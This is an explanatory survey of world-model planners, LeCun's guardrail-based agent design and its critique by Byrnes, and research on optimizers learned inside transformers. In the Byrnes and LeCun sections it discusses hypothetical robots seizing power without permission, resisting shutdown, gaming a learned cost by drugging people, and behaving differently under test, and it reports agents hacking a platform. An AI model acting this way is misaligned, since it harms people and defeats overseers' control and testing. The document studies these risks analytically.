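Gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction, so it needs more updates when the cost curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, and the number of updates needed is roughly proportional to it. Ignoring changes to the plan that don't affect the end point, the condition number is about 5 for the 5-step plan and about 46,000 for the 30-step plan.

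A real predictor's Jacobians also change from state to state, which can make the cost jagged and full of local minima. Obstacles add more local minima, because a good plan may have to move away from the goal before reaching it.

Zhou and colleagues compared gradient descent with the cross-entropy method by carrying out each plan without replanning. Gradient descent reached the goal in 22% of tasks in a simulated maze and 28% on PushT, the block-pushing task, while the cross-entropy method reached it in 80% and 86%. The PushT goals lay within 25 actions, or five predictions, so long products of Jacobians are unlikely to be the main reason that gradient descent did poorly on that task. Terver and colleagues later tested two gradient planners and two sampling planners on models of this type, and recommended the cross-entropy method for both simulated navigation and real robot arms.

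### Training the world model for the planner

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, looked at how a world model's training could cause gradient-based planning to fail. The model is trained to make accurate predictions for recorded actions, but a gradient planner also needs useful gradients at actions that may not be in the recordings. On 50 maze tasks, they compared the cost the model predicted with the cost after a simulator carried out the actions. Gradient descent lowered only the predicted cost, while the cross-entropy method lowered both.

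The first of two changes tried in training, online world modeling, adds the states that the planner visits to the training data. The planner uses gradient descent to plan actions from the start of a recorded trajectory to its end. The method then requires a simulator to run those actions, and the model is trained on the states that actually result.

The second, adversarial world modeling, needs only the existing recordings. For each recorded step, the program finds a small change to the latent state and the action that increases the prediction error. It gets the direction from the sign of the error's gradient, which takes one extra backward pass. It then trains the model to predict the original next state despite the change. This target is slightly wrong, since a different action usually has a slightly different result, but training on it discourages steep, erratic responses to small changes.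 Success fell when the changes to the latent state were too large.

The table gives the percentage of 50 tasks solved with replanning. The arm in Reacher has two joints, and Wall requires moving between two rooms through a door.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, planner's states added | Gradient, adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
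| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

On two other tasks, arranging a rope and gathering loose particles, gradient planning with adversarial training matched the cross-entropy method or scored within two points of it on a 100-point scale.

Adversarial training clearly helped the gradient planner. The comparison with sampling is less certain because both the model and the planner differ, and the lead on PointMaze is only three tasks. The gradient planner also did much better on the original model than it had in 2024. Agrawal and colleagues let it replan after each block of actions and used a cost that also counts the distance of intermediate states from the goal.

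Gradient planning was much faster than the cross-entropy method. For each plan, it updated a single action sequence 100 times, while the cross-entropy method tried 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds. Counting backward passes, gradient planning did the equivalent of about 300 rollouts, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method. In timed tests on PushT using one A100 GPU, gradient planning took from seconds to a couple of minutes, while the cross-entropy method took from a few minutes to over half an hour.

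Online modeling, which adds the planner's own states to the training data, helped only on PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap. Their plots support this, since the cost on PushT became smoother after adversarial training but stayed about as jagged after online modeling. However, the test was limited because the online method made only one training pass over 500 to 6,000 planned trajectories.

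Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, smooth the cost by changing the latent space instead. They take the change from each latent state to the next, vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, and penalize the angle between successive changes, so that recorded movements follow straighter paths. For linear models, they proved that the condition number of a K-step plan is at most a constant times

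((1 + ε) / (1 − ε))²⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾,

where ε measures how far the state's Jacobian is from the identity matrix, which would leave the state unchanged. In the earlier example ε is 0.2. If the two factors were 1.02 and 0.98 instead of 1.2 and 0.8, ε would be 0.02, and the condition number of the 30-step plan would fall from 46,000 to about 3. In four simulated environments with nonlinear predictors, straightening improved the success of a simple gradient planner by 20–60% without replanning and 20–30% with it.

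### Plans that succeed only in the model

The optimizer's curse, the tendency to pick plans that the model overrates, also affects gradient planners. Liu and colleagues write the predicted cost as the true cost minus an error they call optimism, ε(a), which is unrelated to the ε above. The direction of descent then has two parts:

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a).

The gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the actions is the gradient of the true cost plus the gradient of the model's error. Following the first term improves the plan, while following the second makes the model's prediction for that plan less accurate. The second term can be larger even when the error is small, if the error changes quickly as the actions change.

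One test used AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. It used the world model from *H-JEPA* (2026), whose upper levels choose subgoals for the lower ones, and the planner took up to 90 gradient steps. At 720 points in the maze, the test reset the simulator and carried out the plan as it stood after different numbers of steps. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then barely changed, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so optimism (the true error minus the predicted error) rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

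The same model could still compare plans from other sources. In another test, Liu and colleagues gave it eight plans at a time and checked whether the one with the lowest predicted error was the best. Choosing at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Model picked the best | True error of the plan picked | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
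| Recorded movements | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Network trained to propose plans for a given goal | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

After a long gradient search, the model ranked plans no better than chance. Its rankings were most accurate for recorded movements, but those movements were made without regard to the current goal, so even the plan it picked ended far from it.

Plans found by sampling can also get worse with more optimization. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the cross-entropy method on DINO-WM's Wall task and carried out the current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier round had solved. In the other six, they failed on 8%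 or less. On PointMaze, the cross-entropy method's final plans failed on none of these problems, which agrees with the small gap that Agrawal and colleagues found for it there. Agrawal and colleagues describe sampling as more robust to model error, but that seems to depend on the task.

On Wall, much of the error came from a fault in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, and the planner exploited the resulting errors with oversized actions. Correcting the positions and retraining raised success from 39% to 82%.

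Tian and colleagues also propose a repair that does not require finding such faults. A small network estimates the total of the five actions between two consecutive predicted states. The planner adds a penalty when this estimate differs from the planned total, because the actions in a plan that exploits an error often do not match its predicted states. This raised success on Wall to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time in the two cases they timed. With replanning, the penalty raised success on Wall only from 88% to 89%, but on a task of moving a cube it raised success from 70% to 81%. The penalty can also reduce success where there is little to repair, as in one PushT test, where success fell from 67% to 52%.

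Other failures happen because the search is too weak. Jia and colleagues tested two world models on 96 PushT tasks. Even with an improved cross-entropy method, planning failed on 25 tasks with one model and 18 with the other. The search caused 19 and 14 of these failures, respectively.

### Avoiding the long product of Jacobians

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* introduces GRASP, a planner that treats the intermediate states as unknowns and adjusts them together with the actions. It penalizes any mismatch between a state and the model's prediction from the state before,

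Σₜ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖².

Each term involves only one prediction, so its gradient has no long product of derivatives, and the program can compute all the terms in parallel. But adjusting states also creates a new way to exploit the model, because a tiny, meaningless change to a latent state could make the model predict that the robot would reach a distant goal in one step. GRASP therefore blocks gradients through the state that enters each prediction, and instead adds a penalty for each prediction's distance from the goal. It also adds noise to the states and regularly runs a few steps of ordinary gradient descent on the full rollout.

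The table shows success rates and median planning times for successful plans on PushT, from *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*.

| Steps in the plan | Cross-entropy method | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100%, 1.3 s | 99%, 0.5 s | 100%, 1.5 s |
| 30 | 76%, 23.6 s | 69%, 25.3 s | 75%, 9.1 s |
| 50 | 30%, 96.2 s | 38%, 76.3 s | 43%, 15.2 s |
| 80 | 3%, 132.2 s | 6%, 161.3 s | 10%, 58.9 s |

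Sampling is slightly better than plain gradient descent at 30 steps and slightly worse at 50, but all three methods mostly fail on the longest plans. The paper counts a plan as successful if it reaches the goal under the learned world model. A plan that exploits a prediction error could therefore count as a success, so the figures are a better measure of the search than of the robot's likely performance.

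Another solution is to plan in a few large steps and then fill in the details. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains one model to predict far ahead and another to predict short movements, and uses the first model's predictions as subgoals for the second. On a real Franka arm given a single goal image, this raised pick-and-place success from 0% to 70%.

A learned value function also allows shorter plans. TD-MPC2, by Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang, learns to predict rewards as well as latent states, and samples short action sequences to maximize

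Σ γᵗ R(zₜ, aₜ) + γᴴ Q(z_H, a_H),

where the sum covers the H steps of the plan. R is the predicted reward, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and Q estimates all the reward that will follow after the plan ends. The planner can then look only a few steps ahead, but Q is another learned function with errors that a search can exploit. The method also depends on rewards during training. When Zhou and colleagues trained it without them and planned toward goal pictures, it solved none of their maze, wall, arm or pushing tasks.

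### When to use gradients, samples or both

The choice between sampling and gradient descent depends heavily on the number of values in each action. PushT actions have two, which suits sampling. Agrawal and colleagues also tested planning on recordings of people wearing cameras, where each action has 48 numbers describing how the body moves. On the longest plans, gradient descent did better than the cross-entropy method, even without adversarial training. The cross-entropy method used only 128 samples in each of 10 rounds, so a larger search might have narrowed the difference.

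Sampling is safer when the cost is jagged, because it only needs to find some good candidates and rank them correctly, while gradient descent is better when the cost is smooth and computing time is limited. Long plans make the gradient badly conditioned but also give sampling far more combinations to search, so plan length alone does not determine which method is better.

Hybrid planners use sampling to find a promising region and gradients to refine the result. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) takes gradient steps within each round of sampling, while *CEM-GD* (2021) samples first, then refines the best action sequence with 10 gradient steps.

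More recent hybrids start from plans proposed by a trained network. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) refine such a plan by gradient descent and add a second cost that compares a decoded description of the predicted end state with that of the goal. Their system averaged 94.8% across four types of task, against 77.5% for the cross-entropy method on the same frozen world model. The comparison does not separate the effect of the gradients from that of the proposals or the extra cost.

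Liu and colleagues did separate these effects. Their planner, CriticJEPA, generates many proposals, takes a few gradient steps from each with a penalty for moving far from it, and uses the world model to choose among the results. The table shows success on AntMaze, averaged over three world models, and the number of arithmetic operations per task, in trillions.

| Planner | Success | Computation |
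|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 gradient steps from random starts | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no search | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Best of many proposals, no gradient steps | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Fewer proposals, five gradient steps each | 89.1% | 5.11 |

In a separate test with one of the models and a fixed number of proposals, two gradient steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, but with twenty steps it fell to 90.7%. Refinement can also make working plans fail. On one version of the cube task, a single unrefined proposal succeeded every time, while the planner with five gradient steps succeeded 92% of the time.

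## LeCun's proposed agent with fixed and learned costs

The robot planners in the last two sections mostly score a plan by how close it comes to a goal picture. A robot that works around people also needs to check whether it is about to hit someone. In his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent with many separate costs. He has since argued that such an agent could be safe by design.

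### Six modules and two kinds of cost

A perception module turns camera images and other signals into an estimate s of the state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts how that state would change under them. The cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls its energy, and a short-term memory stores states with their costs. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the other five for the task at hand.

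The cost of a state is a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

The terms ICᵢ make up the intrinsic cost, which stays fixed during training. For a robot, they might measure damage, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a cost for the pain of nearby people. The terms TCⱼ make up the critic, a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost.

To train the critic, the program takes a past state from memory together with the intrinsic cost some time δ later, and reduces

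‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖².

Suppose a robot was far from its charger with 10% of its battery left, and ten minutes later the battery was flat, at an intrinsic cost of 8. If the critic had predicted 2 for the earlier state, the squared-error loss is 36, and training moves the prediction toward 8. The critic will then predict a high cost for a plan that ends far from the charger with a low battery, even if the battery lasts until the plan is over. The value function in TD-MPC2 does a similar job with rewards instead of costs.

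LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the configurator changes the weights uᵢ so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. If the weight on the cost for people's pain fell close to zero, that cost would have almost no influence, even with its formula unchanged. Safety terms would therefore need weights that the configurator cannot lower.

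### Planning and reacting

In planning mode, which LeCun calls Mode-2, the agent runs much the same loop as V-JEPA 2-AC, but the cost module adds up the costs of all the predicted states instead of measuring the distance to a goal image. The actor can lower the total by gradient descent, or by a method such as tree search if small changes in the actions make the cost jump.

Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan for only one task at a time. In the fast mode, Mode-1, a policy network A computes an action from the state in a single pass, a = A(s). The agent trains A to reproduce the actions it found by planning. LeCun compares the two modes to fast and slow thinking in people.

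The policy network can also give the planner its starting point, as the proposal network in CriticJEPA does. In that system, following one proposal without search succeeded only about half as often as the full planner, so a policy network can be a poor substitute for planning. Acting without planning also affects safety, because in Mode-1 the cost module does not check an action before the robot takes it.

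### The claim of safety by design

In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun divides the costs into a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to ensure safety. The guardrails apply to every predicted state in a plan. When the agent plans at several levels of detail, each level has its own guardrails.

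LeCun contrasts this with large language models, which developers make safer by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes what a model tends to do, but LeCun argues that it cannot make the model controllable. An objective-driven agent chooses its actions by minimizing a cost, so it should avoid plans that violate its guardrails if they are part of that cost. LeCun concludes that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction".

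LeCun repeated the argument in a 2025 LinkedIn post, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He argued that engineers should design an AI system so that everything it does serves a goal people have set for it, "subject to guardrails". He considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails, and he would add many simple rules. One of his examples, reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, is that a robot should not swing its arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

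The design lets engineers inspect the predicted states and the value of each cost term before the robot moves, and add a rule without retraining the whole system. But the guardrails constrain only actions that go through the planner. In Mode-1, the robot could break a guardrail whenever the policy network imitates planning badly. Checking each fast action against the world model and the guardrails first would help, but it would slow the robot somewhat.

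### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, responded to the 2022 paper in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He argues that no one knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a capable agent controllable or kind, and that some of the costs LeCun suggests would make it less so.

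If the world model predicts that people may not recharge the robot, the cost for a low battery will be lower for plans that secure a power supply without anyone's permission. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Byrnes expects the same effect from useful goals such as designing a better solar cell, so removing the battery cost would not solve the problem.

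LeCun's social terms are supposed to counteract this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes imagines one way to build them. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is with people, whether they are happy, whether they are praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. The designers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost. A robot that strapped people to beds and gave them a constant supply of heroin might then score almost perfectly, because the people near it would be happy, praise it, and feel no pain. Byrnes argues that the design gives no strong reason to think the robot wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

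Both learned functions in the example can be wrong. The frozen network may give the wrong output for scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic may mispredict the frozen network's output for plans unlike those in memory. Byrnes relates the first error to outer alignment, which here means that the intrinsic cost matches what the designers want. He relates the second to inner alignment, meaning that the agent's evaluation of a plan matches the intrinsic cost the plan would lead to. Freezing the intrinsic cost does not keep the critic accurate. Because the planner searches for low cost, it will tend to find both kinds of error, as the gradient planners in the previous section did with their world models.

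One could add a penalty for plans unlike anything in the training data. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. This would matter much less for a robot that only clears tables.

A reader objected that the intrinsic cost would take the agent's internal state as input instead of raw video, and the 2022 paper supports this reading. Byrnes replied that people would then have to rate states they can't easily interpret. Perception also keeps learning, so the same numbers could come to represent something else, and a frozen cost formula would no longer measure the same thing. Designers could avoid this by freezing perception too, as Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder, but then the agent could not improve how it represents the world. Another commenter suggested letting the world model change only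 slowly, so that people and the rest of the system can keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a longer reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture.

Byrnes accepts that a suitable cost probably exists, since human brains sometimes produce kindness. But he thinks it might work only in an agent that grows up in a human body among people. He wants researchers to solve this problem before they build the rest of the agent.

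### LeCun's answer

LeCun's 2024 slides, which do not mention Byrnes, propose solving the alignment problem by trial and error, with tests in sandboxes, which are closed environments where mistakes do no outside harm. LeCun adds that people already know how to design objectives for "human and superhuman entities", because they do so when they make laws.

LeCun's comparison with law is less reassuring than he intends. Laws restrain companies, but companies look for loopholes that courts and legislatures have to keep closing. Trial and error is a better answer when failures are visible and reversible, so it should work well for rules about knives. It is less convincing for a rule that the agent submit to humans, because an agent capable enough to get around that rule might behave differently in a test.

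LeCun also expects that there will be time for testing. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI advances gradually in many areas, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear, and that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

Earlier that month, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable", blamed leaky sandboxes, and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. If so, the incidents show why an agent needs guardrails for whatever a request leaves out. They also weaken the case for relying on sandboxes, at least as companies currently build them.

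The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. LeCun's slides list learning the cost modules as an unsolved problem, along with preventing bad plans where the world model is uncertain. They disagree mainly about whether ordinary engineering will solve these problems along the way.

### A household robot with a knife

Suppose a robot is carrying a knife across a kitchen where someone is standing. The robot has a task cost T, which rises with delay, and a learned guardrail cost G, which estimates the danger to people on a scale from 0 to 1. Its planner minimizes T + λG, where λ is the penalty weight.

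| Plan | T | G | Total with λ = 5 | Total with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the person to move | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reach past the person | 4 | 1 | 9 | 14 |

With λ = 5 the robot reaches past the person, and with λ = 10 it waits. But if food is burning and waiting has a cost of 20, the robot reaches past the person even with λ = 10. It takes the dangerous plan whenever the saving in T is greater than λ times the increase in G. Designers who know that T can never exceed 100 could set λ above 100, which would rule out any plan with G = 1, but a plan with G = 0.05 would add only about 5 to the total. Summing the learned energies of puzzle rules raised a similar problem of scale.

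A hard constraint removes this trade-off. The planner discards every plan with G above, say, 0.1, and chooses the remaining plan with the lowest T. It will not choose to reach past the person, no matter how much food is burning.

In a third plan, the robot reaches around an open cupboard door. The person is behind the door, so the true danger is 1, but the learned guardrail gives 0.05. If T is 6, the total with λ = 10 is 6.5, which is lower than the total for waiting. The hard constraint also permits this plan, so the robot injures the person under either rule. A limit of 0.01 would reject the plan, but a learned estimate is rarely exactly zero, so that limit might also reject many harmless plans. The robot would then need a fallback, and even stopping can be dangerous if it is holding a hot pan.

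A larger search makes such errors more likely to matter. If the guardrail misses one dangerous plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent, then a search that considers 1,000 dangerous plans has a 63% chance of including at least one that the guardrail misses. The robot will choose that plan if it is also the quickest.

Even a perfect guardrail could fail if the world model wrongly predicts that the person will stand still. LeCun suggests in his slides that the planner could consider several possible futures and plan for the worst of them. This would help only if the futures the model predicts include one in which the person moves.

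It is not clear whether LeCun intends guardrails as costs that the agent can trade off against its task or as constraints. The 2022 paper describes a weighted sum, and in the slides the agent minimizes task and guardrail costs together, which allows the trade-off. The 2025 post uses the phrase "subject to guardrails", which is how engineers usually describe a constraint.

### What exists in late 2026

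LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The article also reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 found that current models are brittle. AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that can plan actions "subject to safety guardrails" for uses such as robotics, healthcare and industrial control.

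The planners from the last two sections implement several parts of the 2022 proposal.

| Part of the proposal | Closest working example | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and world model | V-JEPA 2-AC, RoboJEPA | One predicted outcome for each plan |
| Planning mode | Cross-entropy and gradient planners | Cost is mostly distance to a goal |
| Fast mode | Proposal network in CriticJEPA | Mainly supplies starting points for a search |
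| Critic | Value function in TD-MPC2 | Predicts task reward, not a fixed intrinsic cost |
| Intrinsic cost and guardrails | Limit on movement size in V-JEPA 2-AC | Keeps actions close to the training data; not a safety rule |
| Configurator | None of these systems | – |

These systems therefore leave three parts of the proposal untested: a fixed intrinsic cost with several drives, a critic trained to predict that cost, and a configurator that sets the weights. They show that a robot can plan with a learned world model, but provide little evidence about whether guardrails would keep it safe. Researchers could test this directly, starting with the knife rule. They could give a planner a learned guardrail, increase the amount of search, and count how often the robot's real movements break the rule.

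## Optimizers found inside trained networks, and the Mesa layer that builds one in

The designers of the systems described so far built the search for answers into them, but training can also produce an optimizer that nobody designed. Researchers have closely studied this in small transformers that fit a model to the examples in their input, and in a game-playing network that plans dozens of moves ahead. The work on transformers also inspired the Mesa layer, a new built-in optimizer that solves a small regression problem each time it processes a token.

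### An attention layer that takes a gradient step

A language model can often solve a new problem in the same way as a few solved examples in its prompt, although its weights do not change. This is called in-context learning. One possible explanation is that the network fits a small model to the examples as it reads them.

An attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. To update a token, an ordinary layer compares its query with every key, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values using those weights. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the update is simply

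Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q).

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this sum can equal a step of gradient descent. Suppose the context contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the small model predicts y = wx. Its squared error and the gradient are

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)² and ∇L(w) = Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x_q is then

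wx_q = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x_q),

which is linear attention with the inputs as keys, the targets as values and x_q as the query, multiplied by η.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 1/5, the gradient step gives w = (2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/5 = 2, so the prediction is 6. The attention layer makes the same prediction without computing w. It multiplies the query by each key to get 3 and 6, weights the values 2 and 4 by these numbers to get 6 + 24 = 30, and divides by 5 to get 6.

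The answer is exactly right for the rule y = 2x only because 1/5 is the ideal step size for these two pairs. If the same pairs appear twice in the context, the sum doubles and the prediction becomes 12. (The 2022 paper averages the error over the pairs instead of adding it up, which avoids this problem but requires the layer to adjust for the number of pairs.)

Each further layer can take another step. With a step size of 1/10, the first layer predicts 3 for the query. It also subtracts its predictions for the two examples from their targets, leaving errors of 1 and 2. The second layer uses these errors as its targets and adds (1 × 1 + 2 × 2)/10 × 3 = 1.5 to the prediction for the query, for a total of 4.5. Two steps of gradient descent on w give the same result.

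### Trained layers that match the theory

This construction shows what attention can do, but training might find a different solution. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on random linear regression problems, each with 10 input variables and 10 examples, using new problems throughout training.

A single trained layer of linear attention had the same error as one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the theoretical weights, and a layer that used the average of the two sets did equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. This is good evidence that the layer performs a gradient step, because unrelated methods that both work well in training would probably fail differently elsewhere.

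Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their layers also transformed the inputs by

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x,

where X contains the inputs in the context and γ is a learned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so the loss has more even curvature and descent goes faster. Uneven curvature is also what slows gradient planners on long plans. In the robot planners, researchers had to work out a remedy, but here training found one.

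Softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use, fitted the theory less well. One head could not match a gradient step, but two came much closer because the network can subtract one head's output from the other's and cancel much of the distortion from the softmax.

### An optimizer learned from predicting sequences

Since those networks trained only on regression problems, it isn't very surprising that they learned to do regression. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tested networks that trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. In the simplest task, each observation followed from the last by

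sₜ₊₁ = Wsₜ + noise,

with a new random matrix W for every sequence. The network cannot memorize W, so it has to estimate it from the observations so far. The 2023 paper proposes that it does this by reducing the error of a linear model Φ on every earlier step:

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖², summed over the steps before t.

One prediction of the theory is that the network must first join each observation to the one before it, because the input supplies them separately. von Oswald and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. In the trained network, a probe could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output.

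They then simplified the problem by pairing the observations before giving them to the network. A single layer of linear attention learned to perform almost exactly one gradient step, and the pattern was visible in its weights. Networks with six such layers were harder to interpret, but the original 3,200 numbers per attention head could be replaced by an expression with only 16, with almost no change in error. As the theory predicts, probes for the next observation became more accurate with each layer and as the context grew.

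Finally, the researchers tested complete transformers with softmax attention. Networks with three and seven layers had almost the same prediction error as three and seven steps, respectively, of an improved form of gradient descent. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for the lowest error, not to imitate the transformers, which makes the match more convincing. The evidence is still weaker than for a single layer, where the weights match, because different algorithms can have similar errors and a probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it.

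The theory also explains a flaw in how the trained networks handled ordinary regression examples given in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. The first layer paired each item with the next, so it treated y₁ as the answer to x₁, but also x₂ as the answer to y₁. The false pairs made predictions worse and could make the error rise briefly before it fell, which also sometimes happens in large language models. Adding a trained separator token after each (x, y) pair reduced the error considerably.

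### Why language models may work differently

These experiments used small networks and artificial data. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi examined LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, and concluded that it probably learns from examples in its prompt by some method other than gradient descent.

Their best argument is about the order of the examples. A gradient step adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order doesn't affect it. But LLaMA's predictions varied considerably when the researchers put the same eight examples in 10 different orders. They varied more than the predictions of copies fine-tuned with common methods that can depend on order.

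Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with actual gradient descent. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the examples they would otherwise have put in the prompt, then compared the ten most likely next tokens under each method. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news classification task, its accuracy was 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512, and the higher figure was about what prompting achieved with far fewer examples.

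Another argument, based on how sparse the matrices are, is less convincing. In the 2022 construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model of LLaMA's size, while the real matrices are much denser. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

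The fine-tuning comparison is also limited because it changes LLaMA's own weights, whereas in the theory the network adjusts a small model within its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning a single value matrix, but they could not test every part of the network that might contain such a model. The results are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning always equals gradient descent on the examples, but they don't rule out a gradient-like process that works alongside others.

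Later studies found that even small transformers do not always learn gradient descent. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns it under a certain condition, but generally learns something else otherwise. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on regression problems. When the targets came from a different distribution than in training, its accuracy fell much more than that of gradient descent, so it was probably not running a standard algorithm. The small transformer in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) mainly used a direct formula instead of taking steps. It computed the formula using layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal vectors.

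Other work finds that any transformer performs an update that resembles learning. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that a simplified transformer block responds to its context as if the context had changed the block's weights. For example, suppose an attention layer outputs 1 without the context and 3 with it, and the block multiplies this output by a weight of 2. The result with the context is 2 × 3 = 6. Without the context, the weight would have to be 6 to give the same result, so the context acts like an increase of 4 in the weight. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to later blocks and more realistic ones. But this equivalence holds whatever the network has learned, so it can't show that training produced an optimizer.

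Kaneko and Baldwin (*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, 2026) studied prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. They proved that attention can combine these answers in the same way as policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In real language models, attention to an example correlated strongly with its score, but this would also happen if the model had learned to imitate good examples. A 2026 survey, *Beyond the Black Box*, still describes how in-context learning works as an open question.

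### MesaNet solves the regression exactly

If transformers approximate regression over many layers, a layer that solves the regression directly might do better. The 2023 paper introduced such a layer, the Mesa layer. On the artificial sequences, a network with one softmax layer and one Mesa layer had lower error than a standard transformer with seven layers.

The original Mesa layer processed tokens one after another, which made training very slow. It also became unstable when the network learned to forget old tokens. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) solved both problems and trained language models with up to a billion parameters.

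At each token, the layer finds the linear map Φ that best predicts the values seen so far from their keys:

Φ = argmin over Φ of ½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + a penalty on large entries of Φ.

The full version gives older tokens less weight. The layer does not need to store the tokens, because the solution depends only on two running sums, G = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ. Its output is

Φq = G(H + Λ)⁻¹q,

where Λ comes from the penalty. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), G is 10 and H is 5. With no penalty, the answer for the query 3 is 10/5 × 3 = 6. If the pairs appear twice, G and H both double and the answer is still 6, whereas the single gradient step gave 12.

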